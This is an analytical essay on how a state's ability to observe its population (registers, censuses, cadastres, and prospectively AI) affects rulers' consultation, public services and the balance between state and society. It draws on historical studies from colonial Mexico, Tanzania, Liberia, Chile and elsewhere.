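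The relationship was strong in much of the Americas and close to zero in Africa. Ahmed and Stasavage find this unsurprising, because in their model uneven land matters only where people can credibly threaten to revolt or leave. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute. To test it, someone would need to measure how easily people could leave in each region and check whether the relationship is weak where leaving was hard.

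### Officials in place of councils

The claim that officials can replace a council matters more for AI. Ahmed and Stasavage report results from the same sample suggesting that officials and councils could be substitutes. Stasavage's book adds histories of large states. Around 1300, the kings of England and France collected a tiny share of their countries' output in central taxes, while the Song emperors of China in 1086 and the Abbasid caliphs in Iraq in 850 collected upwards of ten times that share. Although Philip the Fair of France had a reputation as a centraliser, his permanent central staff numbered only a few dozen, so he had to negotiate with one local group after another for money.

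Iraq is Stasavage's most revealing case, because the rulers there changed how they governed after they acquired a bureaucracy. In Arabia before Islam, and apparently under Muhammad, leaders governed by consultation. They had no officials, and unhappy followers could move away. The Muslim conquerors of Iraq then took over a tax bureaucracy that the Sasanian Empire had built within the previous century or so. Caliphs could now collect revenue without much consultation, and the caliphate became hereditary. But the conquest also spread the community over thousands of miles, which made face-to-face consultation much harder. This case alone can't separate the effect of better information from the effect of distance.

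China supports this view less than its place in the book suggests. Stasavage says in an interview (Democracy Paradox, *David Stasavage on Early Democracy and its Decline*) that the earliest Chinese records show no tradition of council government. China therefore shows that a state with a strong bureaucracy can do without councils, but not that its bureaucracy displaced any. Elsewhere, too, countries where states formed early tend to be less democratic today, but Hariri (2012), in *The Autocratic Legacy of Early Statehood*, attributes this to strong indigenous states limiting the spread of European institutions during colonisation.

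More recent work by Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues (2026), *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time*, complicates the idea that bureaucracy favours autocracy. They used texts and physical remains, such as palaces and public squares, to score 40 cases from 31 past polities on how concentrated power was and how far ordinary people could take part. Power tended to be more widely shared where officials held rule-bound posts earned on merit, while government tended to be autocratic where officials were the ruler's relatives and allies. This difference accounted for about half of the variation in autocracy among the 31 cases with enough evidence.

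Feinman and colleagues suggest that a government that taxes a broad population needs competent collectors and has to bargain with the people it taxes. If so, bureaucracy and consent can grow together. They did not measure how well officials could observe output, so their results don't directly contradict the argument about information. But the results are a reason not to assume that every new tax office is a step towards autocracy.

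### Silver and mercury in colonial Mexico

A study of colonial Mexico comes closer to isolating the effect of information, because a new technology suddenly let the Spanish Crown see more in some districts than in others. After the conquest, the Crown governed much of the territory through *encomiendas*, grants that let conquistadors and other elites extract tribute and labour from local people in exchange for collecting revenue and keeping order. Holders usually kept these grants for life. Over time the Crown replaced many *encomiendas* with *corregimientos*, salaried offices that it typically filled for one year at a time.

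In *Fiscal Legibility and State Development* (2021), Garfias and Sellars explain why a ruler might tolerate powerful grant-holders. When tribute falls, a distant ruler doesn't know whether the year was bad or the collector was idle. The ruler can reward effort by letting the collector keep a large share of the revenue, or pay less and threaten dismissal. The second option works well only if the ruler can tell bad luck from idleness.

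In the model, a good year comes with probability *p*, and the ruler's information about the year is correct with probability *q*. A hard-working collector is dismissed by mistake when the year is bad but the ruler believes it was good, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). If half of all years are good and the information is right 60 percent of the time, the ruler wrongly dismisses a hard-working collector in 20 percent of years. If the information is right 90 percent of the time, this falls to 5 percent. Replacing a collector is costly, so direct control is worthwhile only when the ruler's information is accurate enough. A ruler whose information is far below that threshold has little reason to pay for a slight improvement.

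In the 1550s, miners in Mexico began to refine silver with mercury, a method that became known as the patio process. Nearly all the mercury came from Spain, and the Crown held a monopoly on it from 1559. Refiners needed roughly one pound of mercury for each mark of silver (an old unit of weight), so royal officials could use mercury sales to estimate how much silver each area was producing. They could also judge how well the surrounding economy was doing, since the mines paid wages and bought local goods.

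Garfias and Sellars followed 144 districts by decade from the conquest to 1650 and recorded what share of the holdings in each had moved to direct rule. They compared the change in districts with mines to the change in districts without them. This difference-in-differences design removes the effect of anything that changed all districts equally, such as a royal policy of centralisation. The comparison is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have followed similar paths, and they had shown no clear difference before the new process arrived. Afterwards, direct rule rose by 13 to 15 percentage points more in the mining districts. This was a large effect, given that about half of holdings were under direct rule across all districts and decades.

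Mercury also made mining more profitable, so the Crown may simply have wanted control of valuable districts. Garfias and Sellars tested this explanation using cochineal, a red dye whose price in Europe tripled between 1580 and 1620. The boom made dye-producing districts more valuable but no easier to monitor. Direct rule there rose by only 1 to 4 points more than elsewhere, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. This evidence is helpful but not decisive, because the dye boom came a generation later, when the Crown had already taken over many holdings, and because silver was especially important to royal finances.

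Garfias and Sellars also found some evidence that better information led the Crown to invest in getting more. The Crown later set up royal treasuries closer to the mining districts, although this result was not statistically significant once they added controls. In the published article, they measured investment by post offices instead and reported that mining areas received more of it too. If the pattern is real, one cheap improvement in a state's information could make later surveys and offices worth paying for.

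The grant-holders were the ones who lost power in Mexico. The villagers who paid the tribute had no council with a say over it under either arrangement. So the study gives good evidence that better information lets a central ruler take power from local intermediaries, but no direct evidence on whether rulers then stop seeking the consent of the governed.

### From harvests to AI

Ahmed and Stasavage predict that patterns of council government will change as rulers' information changes, because their mechanism implies no permanent link between a region's geography and its politics. One possible cause of such change they name is "technological change making it easier to observe production".

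AI fits that description. A tax office could use it to compare invoices with bank payments, or to estimate harvests from satellite pictures, without a large staff of inspectors. In the village example, this would make the survey cheaper. The prediction requires only that rulers gain less by bargaining, not that they become crueller. In the Democracy Paradox interview, Stasavage sees a continuing risk that legislatures will weaken if an executive governs more and more independently through the bureaucracy. He does not conclude that countries should abolish their tax offices, because elected governments need a state that can carry out their decisions.

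The Mexican evidence suggests that local intermediaries would lose influence first. A provincial boss who delivers taxes from a region the capital can't observe is in much the same position as an *encomendero*, and software that estimates the region's income would make him easier to replace. Whether the region's people benefit depends on how he treats them and who takes over.

How much AI adds depends on what a government can already see. Countries that tax wages at source learn most workers' incomes from their employers. AI could reveal much more in economies where people work for themselves and keep scattered records, although it would have no data on cash sales that nobody records.

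Rich democracies are also hard to explain with the simplest version of this view. Their governments learned to observe most incomes during the last century and a half, yet they kept holding elections. Stasavage answers that the order of events matters, because England already had a strong parliament, which led the building of its tax bureaucracy.

### What rulers need besides information

Voters in a modern democracy can remove their leaders at elections, so their power doesn't depend on the government needing someone to report the harvest. Even a president who knows every citizen's exact income can lose an election. Voters also have parties and courts to defend that right, which the councils in the historical sample did not. That sample counts a few elders advising a village headman as a council, so a result about such bodies may tell us little about a modern parliament.

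Stasavage also gives other reasons why rulers shared power. Early democracy was easier in small societies, where people could attend meetings. Rulers who could not force people to fight offered them political rights instead. According to Cox, Dincecco and Onorato, historians most often say that Europe's medieval parliaments arose because kings needed to pay for wars. Kings who did not know what people could pay would have found it harder to raise the money, so the two explanations are compatible. But a well-informed king with an expensive war might still have had to bargain.

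People could also win rights by threatening to leave. In Britain's North American colonies, land was plentiful and labour was scarce, so the companies in charge had to share power with settlers who could move elsewhere. Virginia's first assembly met in 1619. The same shortage of labour gave colonists an incentive to enslave Africans, who could not easily escape and blend into the population. What the colony's rulers knew about each group mattered little compared with whether its members could leave. AI could weaken this source of power too if it helps a state find people who have moved, but the state would have to track people rather than measure their output.

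Habits of consultation also seem to outlast the conditions that produced them. Across 73 countries, Ahmed and Stasavage found that those where earlier societies had councils scored about one point higher in 2016 on a seven-point scale of constraints on the executive. The match between earlier societies and modern countries is rough, because modern borders rarely follow the older ones, and in places such as Canada the people who governed by council did not found the modern state. Still, if councils depended only on rulers' ignorance, it would be surprising for early councils to predict constraints on the executive in states that now have censuses and income taxes.

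Finally, a ruler who can see output may still depend on people's willingness to produce it. The village example assumed that people would work just as hard when the ruler took the whole surplus. If they planted less and the average surplus fell from 30 to 15, even a free survey would bring in no more than the council did. Collecting the money also takes cooperation, which a good map doesn't guarantee. *The Limits of Information Capacity* (2026), a study of the Napoleonic cadastre, argues that in unstable political conditions legibility may affect revenue only at the local level. Whether people register at all may also depend on what they get in return.

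A ruler who needs little from the population has less reason to bargain with it, whether or not he has made it legible. In Feinman and colleagues' cases, autocracy was closely associated with revenue from sources such as mines, trade routes, royal estates and war booty, which rulers could control without taxing most of the population.

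## The view that services depend on being seen

A village that hides its harvest from the state keeps more of its grain, but its residents lose any benefits the state distributes by name. A pension office can't pay a widow it has no record of, and a court will struggle to stop the marriage of a 14-year-old if nobody can prove her age. According to World Bank figures cited in *Becoming Legible to the State* (Okunogbe 2021), about 45 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa have no official proof of identity. If neglect does these people more harm than official attention would, they have the most to gain from cheaper records.

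### Registration as recognition

Scott considers registers mostly from the official's point of view. *Registration and Recognition* (2012), a collection edited by the historians Simon Szreter and Keith Breckenridge, also considers them from the point of view of the people registered. An entry in a register is an official acknowledgement that a person exists, was born on a certain date and has certain parents, and the person can later use it to make a claim.

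When the English government ordered parish registers in 1538, many people feared a new tax. Families later used the registers to prove age, legitimacy and descent in inheritance disputes. The Poor Laws of 1598 and 1601 made each parish tax its better-off residents to support its own poor, and a baptism entry could help paupers show which parish was responsible for them.

But England had the registers for sixty years before it had this system of relief, which took a law and a local tax to create. The system also gave parishes a reason to keep people out. From 1662, magistrates could send newcomers who seemed likely to need help back to the parish where they were legally settled, so evidence that someone belonged to one parish could justify removing them from another.

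Records can also protect weak taxpayers from strong ones, as the French land survey did for owners who had been paying more than their share. The political scientists Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang (2017) generalized this point. Everyone benefits from a road or a school, so each person is tempted to let others pay for it, and a state can prevent this only if it knows who owes what.

### Judging a state by its people's ages

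To measure legibility in many countries, Lee and Zhang looked at how accurately censuses record ages. People who don't know their exact age tend to give a round number, and so do census-takers who have to guess. If ages are accurate, about a tenth of adults will have an age ending in each digit. The Myers index measures how far a census departs from this even spread. It averages over ten overlapping age ranges because there are somewhat fewer people aged 39 than 30, even when nobody rounds.

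Suppose 20 percent of adults give an age ending in 0, 20 percent give one ending in 5, and the other eight digits get 7.5 percent each. The index is then 20, which means 20 percent of people would have to give a different final digit to make the spread even. A perfect census scores 0, and one in which every age ends in the same digit scores 90.

Knowt's *Lee, Zhang*, a set of study notes on the paper, lists 370 censuses from 1960 to 2012 with an average score of about 8. Canada scored 0.18 in 1991 and Pakistan 45.67 in 1973. Countries with more accurate ages had lower infant mortality, higher adult literacy and more children in primary school, even when compared with countries of similar income, democracy, population density and terrain. For Kenya in the 2000s, a one-standard-deviation rise in accuracy would correspond to about 17 fewer infant deaths per 1,000 births. Lee and Zhang also compared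 provinces within 12 countries and found that those with more accurate ages collected slightly more income tax relative to the size of their economies.

Lee and Zhang call these results suggestive rather than causal. The measure is also open to dispute. A'Hearn, Delfino and Nuvolari point out in their work on nineteenth-century Italy that economic historians usually read rounded ages as a sign that people were bad with numbers, while political scientists read them as a sign of a weak state. This matters a lot for the literacy result, because if schooling teaches people both to read and to know their age, accurate ages will go with high literacy even if the government never uses its records.

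The two explanations are hard to separate, because schooling also affects how people deal with officials. Zhang and Lee (2020) argue in *Literacy and State–Society Interactions in Nineteenth-Century France* that people who could read the language of administration found it easier to deal with the state. In the regions where Lee and Zhang could check their measure against birth registration, the correlation was about 0.44, so differences in registration account for only about a fifth of the variation in the measure.

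Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues (2020), in *The Lay of the Land*, didn't use data on ages. They recorded whether 85 states had each of five things at any time since 1789: a regular and reliable census, a civil register, a population register, a statistical agency and regular statistical yearbooks. They combined the answers with item response theory, a method from exam marking that allows for some questions being harder than others. They left out results such as vaccination rates because a measure of state capacity based on those rates couldn't then be used to explain them.

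Information capacity tended to rise when states gave more people the vote, but not when political competition increased. The link with voting rights doesn't fit well with the idea that rulers who have information about their subjects stop consulting them. New voters may have demanded services that required records, or governments may have needed lists of voters. The index can't be used to distinguish these explanations, and it measures what governments set up rather than what people received.

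### Small offices in Chile and Argentina

Capable states may be good at everything, including record-keeping, in which case their records don't explain their other successes. *No taxation without informational foundation* (vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer, 2023) tries to address this possibility for taxation by examining whether the ability to keep records or the ability to tax came first.

They began with Lee and Zhang's legibility scores for the decades since 1980. A rise of one standard deviation in legibility was associated with an increase in tax revenue of 3.1 percentage points of national income, about a third of it from direct taxes, such as those on income and land. They found no clear link with personal income tax, although few taxes depend more on information about individuals. They suggest that this tax raises too little revenue in poorer countries for a link to show.

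In the 1830s Chile's first national land register covered only about 12,000 properties, and its census reached about half of the country's administrative units. The government opened a statistics office in the 1840s with a handful of officials. By 1875 revenue from internal taxes had grown almost 40-fold since 1840, and property taxes were based on valuations of more than 43,000 properties. A new land register, completed in 1874, included urban property for the first time, and the government introduced a tax on urban property in 1878.

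Argentina's national statistics office opened in 1864 with a director, three officials and a concierge, and it cost 0.4 percent of the interior ministry's budget. By the 1890s finance officials had monthly figures for alcohol production, consumption and stocks, which they used to work out the effects of raising the alcohol tax. Age rounding in the census, as measured by the Myers index, fell from 23.7 in 1869 to 17.8 in 1895.

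Offices this small suggest that a state can gather information without being rich. But they could stay small because other people collected the information. Chile's officials relied on provincial governors and on the parish records of the Catholic Church, which already had people in every part of the country. So Chile had considerable administrative capacity before its statistics improved, although much of it belonged to the Church. Colonial Mexico is a clearer case, since the Crown's new information came from a change in mining technology. However, Garfias and Sellars studied who controlled the tribute, not whether villagers got better services.

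Landowners in both Chile and Argentina helped the statisticians because they wanted the results. Chile's large landowners had feared that data on their farms would lead to taxes, but by the late 1860s many had decided that better information would make prices more predictable. In Argentina, the main landowners' association gave the government data and helped collect more, while bargaining over which questions the census would include. Industrialists were warier, and the 1895 census counted their factories well but measured their output and capital badly.

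Chile also shows that a government can stop using records it already has. During the nitrate boom that began in the 1880s, the country abolished its new taxes on property, income and inheritance.

### Land records and income

A land register (cadastre) can help people directly if it lets them prove they own their land, sell it or borrow against it. D'Arcy and colleagues tested whether countries grew richer after creating one. They scored each country's register by the share of territory it covered, multiplied by 0.75 if it had only written descriptions and no maps. A written register covering 40 percent of a country scores 0.3, which is also the size of a typical reform in their data.

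Between 1950 and 2015, moving from no cadastre to a complete one was associated with an immediate rise of about 2 percent in income per person. For 1960 to 2010, the immediate rise was 1.87 percent and the estimated long-run gain was 51 percent, more than double the gain from becoming a democracy. The long-run estimate assumes that the cadastre adds 1.87 percent every year and that about 96.4 percent of any gain carries over into the next year, for an eventual total of 1.87 ÷ 0.036, or about 51 percent. If 95 percent carried over, the total would be only 37 percent. The long-run estimate also has a statistical margin of error that runs from slightly below zero to more than 100 percent.

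The gains appeared in Europe and Africa but were close to zero in Asia and Latin America. In Sweden, France, the Netherlands and Italy, growth had been falling before the full cadastre arrived, and the cadastre came alongside other large reforms, such as new legal codes and schools. Some of the apparent benefit may therefore be recovery from the earlier slowdown, and D'Arcy and colleagues warn against treating their results as proof of causation.

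The evidence of a benefit is better for people who register property. A typical reform was associated with 29 fewer days of waiting, when the average wait was 64 days. In Rwanda, the wait fell from 370 days before the reform to 32 once the government had registered land across the country.

More surprisingly, when a country improved its cadastre, its revenue from property and other direct taxes did not detectably change, while revenue from indirect taxes, such as those on sales, rose. D'Arcy and colleagues suggest that owners felt wealthier and spent more, and that more businesses began to operate formally. vom Hau and colleagues found more direct taxation in more legible countries, but they compared different countries, while D'Arcy and colleagues followed each country over time. The sceptic's explanation would produce this pattern, because capable states would have both good records and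 high direct taxes, but new records alone would not raise those taxes.

### Who registered in Tanzania

National averages can't show who gets the benefits. In Tanzania, people knew that registering could cost them money, because under colonial rule the same officials had often handled both registration and tax. Around the 1965 election, the vice-president had to promise publicly that registering to vote would not lead to a tax bill. Registration was low, so many people probably didn't believe him.

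In 1966 the government made birth registration compulsory in the major towns, which held about 5 percent of the population but a much larger share of the wealth the government could tax directly. The rule covered only children born after a set date, so researchers can compare children born before and after it, both in the towns and in the surrounding districts. The reform raised the share of people with a birth certificate by 6 percentage points. Across the towns and districts compared, only 13 percent had one.

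For those who registered because of the reform, having a certificate greatly increased their chances of going to secondary school and university, but made no difference to whether they attended primary school. It also made them more likely to live in a household with a pension from a government or private job. Their households became more likely to pay tax, especially to the central government, although this estimate comes from a much smaller survey and is less precise. These estimates all assume that nothing else changed for children in those towns at the same time, and the legislation of the period contains no other policy aimed specifically at them.

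The difference between primary school and university probably arose because papers were harder to check in primary schools. A university or a ministry could ask every applicant for a birth certificate, but checking certificates in every village school would have required far more inspectors than the government had. So a certificate helped mainly with things that richer families were more likely to want. The people who registered because of the reform were over twice as likely as average to have a parent with secondary education, and three times as likely to have one with a university education. Fewer people complied where tax collection was heavier, and more did where there were secondary schools.

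This is strong evidence that registered people get things that unregistered people don't, but much weaker evidence that registering everyone would make everyone better off. A birth certificate helped its holder partly because officials turned away people without one. If the number of university places was fixed, each place that went to a registered student was lost to somebody else.

### A photograph of the house in Liberia

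Tax collection in Liberia shows that a government may gain little from information alone. Before 2014, only about 5 percent of taxable properties in Monrovia, the capital, were on the tax register. Okunogbe worked with the Liberia Revenue Authority to send pairs of enumerators door to door in one district. They photographed each building and asked who owned it. An Ebola outbreak then interrupted the work, and the authority did not deliver its tax notices until March 2017.

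The experiment covered 464 owners in four groups. Among those who got a generic notice addressed to "Dear Property Owners", 2.2 percent paid. Adding the owner's name and a photograph of the property had no detectable effect on its own, and neither did adding the legal penalties for not paying. When the notice included the name, photograph and penalties, 9.7 percent paid. A revised version of the paper, Okunogbe's *Becoming Legible to the State* (2025), puts this figure at just over 8 percent and reports that the exercise paid for itself within a year and had effects that lasted into the fourth year.

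Okunogbe explains the result with a simple rule. Let *t* be the tax, *a* the penalty, *p* the chance that the authority knows the owner hasn't paid, and *q* the chance that it then enforces the law. An owner who cares only about money pays if

*p* × *q* × (*t* + *a*) > *t*.

The average tax on a home was $70 a year. Penalties and interest could add about 40 percent, or $28, after a year. An owner who sees a photograph of the house on the notice can be certain the authority knows about it, so *p* is 1. Refusing to pay is still cheaper on average unless the chance of enforcement is above 71 percent (70 ÷ 98). In practice, that chance was far lower for most owners. The authority needed a court ruling to close or seize a property, and it concentrated its few staff on the most valuable ones.

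Okunogbe tested the effect of enforcement on a different group of owners, who had paid at least once and then stopped. All of them received a notice with their name, a photograph and the penalties, and 21 percent paid. When the notice also warned that their property was in the next batch for enforcement, the rate rose by 7 percentage points. These owners had been hard to find. Their addresses on file could be as vague as "18th Street", and the team found only 728 of the 1,382 properties it looked for.

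A complete notice roughly quadrupled payment, but about nine in ten new taxpayers still ignored it. The experiment also didn't track the money after it reached the treasury, so it can't show whether anyone in Monrovia got a better road or clinic. *Measuring State Self-Legibility in the Digital Age*, a conference poster by Phillips, compared different government records of the same schools and clinics to see how well states knew their own facilities. His preliminary assessment was that "not much" happened when a school or clinic became legible.

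### When officials no longer need to ask

AI could raise *p* in Okunogbe's rule very cheaply. Software can find buildings in satellite images and estimate their floor area, although somebody would still have to find out who owns them. But AI does little to raise *q* if the courts are slow and the tax office has few staff, so a city in Monrovia's position could identify the people who don't pay and still collect little from them.

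Lee and Zhang's figures are also a poor guide to how AI would affect services. Countries usually achieved accurate age records after decades of building schools, clinics and registry offices, and a clinic saves infants even if its records are poor. A statistics office could now improve the country's score immediately by using software to correct rounded ages against other files, but that would not make infants any safer.

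The best case for AI on this view is that it could reach people whom registration missed. Poor Tanzanian families had to spend time and money to register a birth, and got little for it. If a health ministry could match clinic records with school lists, it could find children who had no birth certificate and issue one without waiting for their parents to apply. This would remove much of richer families' advantage. It would work less well for families who had never been to a clinic or sent a child to school.

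But a government that can find people without their help has less reason to offer them anything. In Tanzania, the government needed parents to come forward, and access to higher education and good jobs gave some of them a reason to do so. If software can estimate a trader's income from phone and payment records, the tax office gets the information it wanted from registration without giving her a certificate. She can't use an estimate in a government database to prove her age in court or claim a pension, and she may not know that it exists.

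This resembles what happened to councils when rulers learned to measure harvests, except that here each household loses its own small bargaining position. The loss matters more to households that got more from the bargain. Richer Tanzanians got university places and pensions. Poorer ones were offered very little, so they have less to lose, and they would gain if the government chose to enrol the people it found.

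## The view that institutions decide the outcome

A government that discovers unregistered families can enrol them at a clinic, tax them or ignore them. Its choice may depend less on its records than on who can hold it to account. On this view, the same easily gathered information leads to services in one country and repression in another because their courts, elections, newspapers and civic groups differ. Scott also gave institutions a role in explaining disastrous state planning, which he thought required an authoritarian state and a weak civil society as well as legibility.

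### The narrow corridor

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson gave this view its best-known form in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019). They argue that liberty needs both a strong state and a strong society. They call a state too weak to keep order or protect anyone's rights an "absent Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for an all-powerful sovereign. A state that overpowers society is a "despotic Leviathan". The corridor of the title is the space between these two, where they think liberty can survive.

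Mann's table also included states with high infrastructural and low despotic power. *The Narrow Corridor* adds an explanation of how a country stays in that category. It argues that each time the state gains an ability, such as taxing wages at source, citizens have to get better at resisting its misuse and at demanding something in return.

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) gives several reasons why the corridor is narrow. Officials and citizens both keep trying to gain power. The right balance varies with a country's history, so one country can't simply copy another's institutions. New technology can also suddenly strengthen one side. For example, factories made mass protest easier to organise and harder to suppress, and early twentieth-century democracies responded with social insurance and formal collective bargaining.

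The theory is hard to refute because anyone can say afterwards that a free country stayed in the corridor and an unfree one left it. To predict the outcome, a researcher would need to measure the strength of society separately from the freedom it is supposed to produce.

### Two ways out

Bullock and colleagues apply the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system at least as good as the top tenth of skilled adults at a wide range of mental tasks. They think AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side.

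Their most concrete worry about despotism is what they call perfect enforcement. When monitoring becomes cheap, officials can punish small offences they used to overlook. In 2022 US regulators had Tesla recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, a habit it had learned from human drivers. The law forbids this, but traffic officers decide when to enforce it, whereas regulators could see every rolling stop once software did the driving.

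Bullock and colleagues see one benefit in strict enforcement, because it exposes bad laws and creates pressure to change them. But that pressure depends on voters being able to punish lawmakers. They also warn that if a few people control the systems that replace a large civil service, those few will make the decisions that thousands of officials used to share.

Private actors, however, could adopt AI faster than the state. AI could help them build complex financial structures and invent false identities, and billions of AI agents could generate more activity than officials can follow. Bullock and colleagues call the result a "legibility arms race". Digital money has already helped both sides. Electronic payments have helped suppress informal markets in countries such as India, while cryptocurrencies have given money launderers new options.

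The two dangers could easily arise together. An employee whose wages and bank payments reach the tax office automatically can conceal little, however good her software is. A wealthy family with companies in several countries has much more opportunity to use AI for concealment. The state could then be close to despotic for the employee and nearly absent for the family, so an average of its power over them would describe neither case accurately.

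### Rights and administration

Bullock and colleagues also argue that individual rights grew alongside administrative capacity. In early modern Europe, the printing press made record-keeping easier, and merchants wanted governments to enforce property and contracts. Government became more centralised. After the wars of religion, this centralisation paradoxically created the conditions for constitutional limits on rulers, including those that followed England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. Twentieth-century welfare states needed modern bureaucracies.

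The connection makes sense, because many rights require records. A court can more easily protect a farmer's right to a field if it can look up who owns it. But this brief historical sketch does not establish whether administration produced the rights, the rights produced the administration, or trade and war produced both. Stasavage points out that in England a strong parliament led the building of the tax bureaucracy.

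Moller argues in *Democracy First or State First* that representative institutions were already strong in the West when its states were being built. He says scholars on both sides of the debate over whether the state or democracy comes first misrepresent this history when they assume that European countries built their states centuries before they democratised.

### Whether the state has to come first

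Whether a capable state or a secure democracy has to come first matters for advice to countries that have neither. If they have to build the state first, cheap AI surveillance under an autocrat might look like a useful stage of development.

D'Arcy and Nistotskaya (2015) argue for this order in *State First, Then Democracy*. Like Lee and Zhang, they reason that to stop people from leaving the cost of public services to others, a state must know who owes what, and they add that it must be able to punish those who don't pay. People will not volunteer for such monitoring, so rulers have historically imposed it, often violently, but a democratic government has to respect its citizens' preferences. If a country democratises while its state is weak, people keep evading taxes, services stay poor, and the poor services give people another reason to evade. Their example is Greece, which had no property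 register in 2001 and where 35 percent of survey respondents believed that their compatriots cheated on their taxes.

They tested the argument with land records. A country earned points for every year in which it had a state-run cadastre before it became democratic:

- 0.25 for a written register covering less than 75 percent of its modern territory;
- 0.5 for a written register covering more than that;
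- 0.75 for maps covering less than 75 percent;
- 1 for maps covering more than that.

Sweden began its written registers in 1530, started a national mapping project in 1628 and crossed the threshold for democracy in 1914. Its score counts the 98 years between the first two dates at half weight and the 286 years between the last two at full weight, for a total of 335, the joint highest with Finland. Greece scores 37 and Benin 0.

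D'Arcy and Nistotskaya compared up to 66 democracies and found that those with higher scores had less corruption, lower infant mortality and better public services. This held after they accounted for how democratic each country was, how long it had been democratic and how complex its economy was. Among 42 countries with results from the PISA school tests, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with test results about 11 points higher.

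But the index is a poor measure of sequence. It ignores every register a country built after democratising, so it can't show whether those registers worked just as well. It also rises with each year that democracy is delayed. If Sweden had waited until 2014 to democratise, it would have scored 435 with the same maps. Chile scores only 9, although vom Hau and colleagues describe a national land register that its government completed in 1874.

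D'Arcy and Nistotskaya also use the ability to monitor people as a proxy for the ability to enforce rules, because they consider the risk of being caught the main deterrent. Okunogbe's experiment in Monrovia is evidence against that assumption, because most owners who could see that the authority had found their building still didn't pay.

The most serious problem is that the sample includes only countries that had been democratic for at least ten years by 2012. China has very old land records but is excluded because it never became a democracy. A country that builds a strong state first may end up like China instead of Sweden. *Democracy Works, Even in Weak States*, an article from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), questions whether dictators with strong state institutions will give up power at all.

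*Stairways to Denmark*, a 2018 Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) working paper by Gjerlow, Knutsen and colleagues, used a much wider sample to test the state-first argument in three ways. It examined whether the effect of democracy on growth depended on how capable the state was. It matched similar countries that had taken different paths. It also identified the most common orders of institutional change and checked whether any of them predicted faster growth. None of the tests supported the argument.

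| | D'Arcy and Nistotskaya | Gjerlow and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Up to 66 lasting democracies | Almost 180 polities since 1789 |
| Measure of the state | Years of land registers before democracy | State capacity, followed over time |
| Outcome | Present-day services, corruption and administration | Economic growth |
| Finding | Higher scores go with better services | No advantage in building the state first |

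The two findings can both be true, since an economy can grow while its clinics stay poor. But the V-Dem study is a better test of whether state-building should come before democracy, because its sample includes autocracies, which is what a weak state might remain if it postponed democracy. The same team's later book, *One Road to Riches*, added case studies of Denmark and Greece. *State-building prior to democratisation does not enhance economic development*, a summary of the research in The Loop, describes a direct comparison of growth in democracies and autocracies that both had weak states. That comparison is closer to the choice a poor country faces, and it too gave little support to the state-first argument.

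There is also evidence against the claim that democracy keeps a state at its existing capacity. Brambor and colleagues found that information capacity tended to rise when governments extended the vote. *Awakening Leviathan* (Wang and Xu, 2018), which used a worldwide panel to study democracy's effect on state capacity, also challenged the state-first view. Part of the disagreement is about what "state" means, and according to *State First* (2020), earlier studies often mixed together different aspects of the state. The article also finds that good bureaucracies help democracy develop by reducing political polarisation, which is a reason to want competent officials but not to delay elections.

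Cheaper legibility further weakens the case for delaying democracy. D'Arcy and Nistotskaya's argument depends on the premise that only coercion could build a state's capacity to monitor. An elected government can now learn a great deal from employers, banks and satellite images without sending surveyors to every farm. It still needs voters to accept this monitoring, and courts and tax offices that can act on the information.

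### The ratchet

A country that already has both a capable state and a democracy may still not keep them in balance. In *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity*, Alston and Carugati (2026) argue that such countries tend to drift towards more legibility than their citizens chose. They use "opacity" to mean the part of people's lives that the state can't see, whatever the law says.

The drift doesn't require officials with bad intentions. Police officers want to solve crimes, tax inspectors want to find hidden income, and the public often wants them to succeed. Agencies therefore adopt new means of seeing quickly. Legislators and judges take years to respond, and their corrections have three weaknesses:

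- They come late. By the time a court requires warrants for a kind of search, the police have already used it to make arrests, and most of those cases stay closed.
- They usually bind only future collection. The US government began collecting phone records in bulk by 2006, the public found out in 2013, and Congress curtailed the programme in 2015. Alston and Carugati write that the reform left the existing records in place.
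- They leak. A rule that binds one agency may not bind another that can open the same database.

Alston and Carugati accept that judges and legislators can also restrict the state too much, but they claim that mistakes in the other direction last longer. If a court protects privacy too strictly, a later court can relax the rule and collection can resume. If it protects privacy too little, agencies gather and copy data that a later ruling rarely recovers. Opacity would therefore decline even if judges erred equally often in both directions.

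Licence plate readers show how quickly the first step can happen. Flock Safety, founded in 2017, has placed about 90,000 of them in roughly 6,000 US municipalities. Together they make some 20 billion readings a month, which police can search nationwide. Local departments bought the cameras one contract at a time, and no electorate voted on a national network. After journalists and residents drew attention to the network's scale, some towns refused or removed the cameras and states began to pass laws. Alston and Carugati take this as evidence that democratic institutions can govern such systems but are chronically late to do so.

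They do not say how much opacity a country should have. They think a public can legitimately choose extensive surveillance after debating it. In the meantime, people can protect themselves with tools such as encrypted messaging, which spread much faster than laws do.

### Does the ratchet need acceleration?

Alston and Carugati claim that the problem becomes constitutional only because technological change is speeding up. At a constant pace, they write, the ratchet would be tolerable and largely self-correcting. This doesn't fit well with their own account of lasting mistakes, which would cause drift at any pace.

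Suppose a new technology arrives every ten years and exposes 10 more units of people's activity than voters would accept. A law follows five years later. What happens next depends on how much the law repairs:

1. If it removes all 10 units, people are overexposed half the time, but the problem never grows.
2. If it removes only 6, then 4 remain from each round. After 50 years the excess is 20 units, although the pace of change has not increased.
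3. If the law removes all 10 but a new technology arrives every year, five technologies are always awaiting a law, and the excess stays at about 50 units. It grows only if the pace keeps rising.

Alston and Carugati are right that delay alone produces a growing problem only with acceleration. In a footnote, they define the serious case as one in which the acceleration exceeds what institutions can correct. But the gap widens whenever new exposure outpaces repair, even if both rates are steady, so incomplete correction produces a growing problem without acceleration.

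Their conclusion is more plausible if old data lose value. Addresses go out of date, as the early French land maps did. If the 4 leftover units lost half their value every ten years, the total just after each new law would level off at 8 instead of growing without limit, and acceleration would matter again. Some facts hardly go out of date, though, such as a person's face, birthplace and parents. AI could also keep old files useful for longer by matching them to current ones.

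The historical comparison is weaker than the mechanism. Alston and Carugati say that earlier states and their subjects had time to adjust to each other, but they acknowledge that few empirical studies have examined this. Their earliest example doesn't suggest a quick correction, since the first evidence of people in Mesopotamia moving to remote areas to escape taxes and conscription comes almost a thousand years after the invention of writing.

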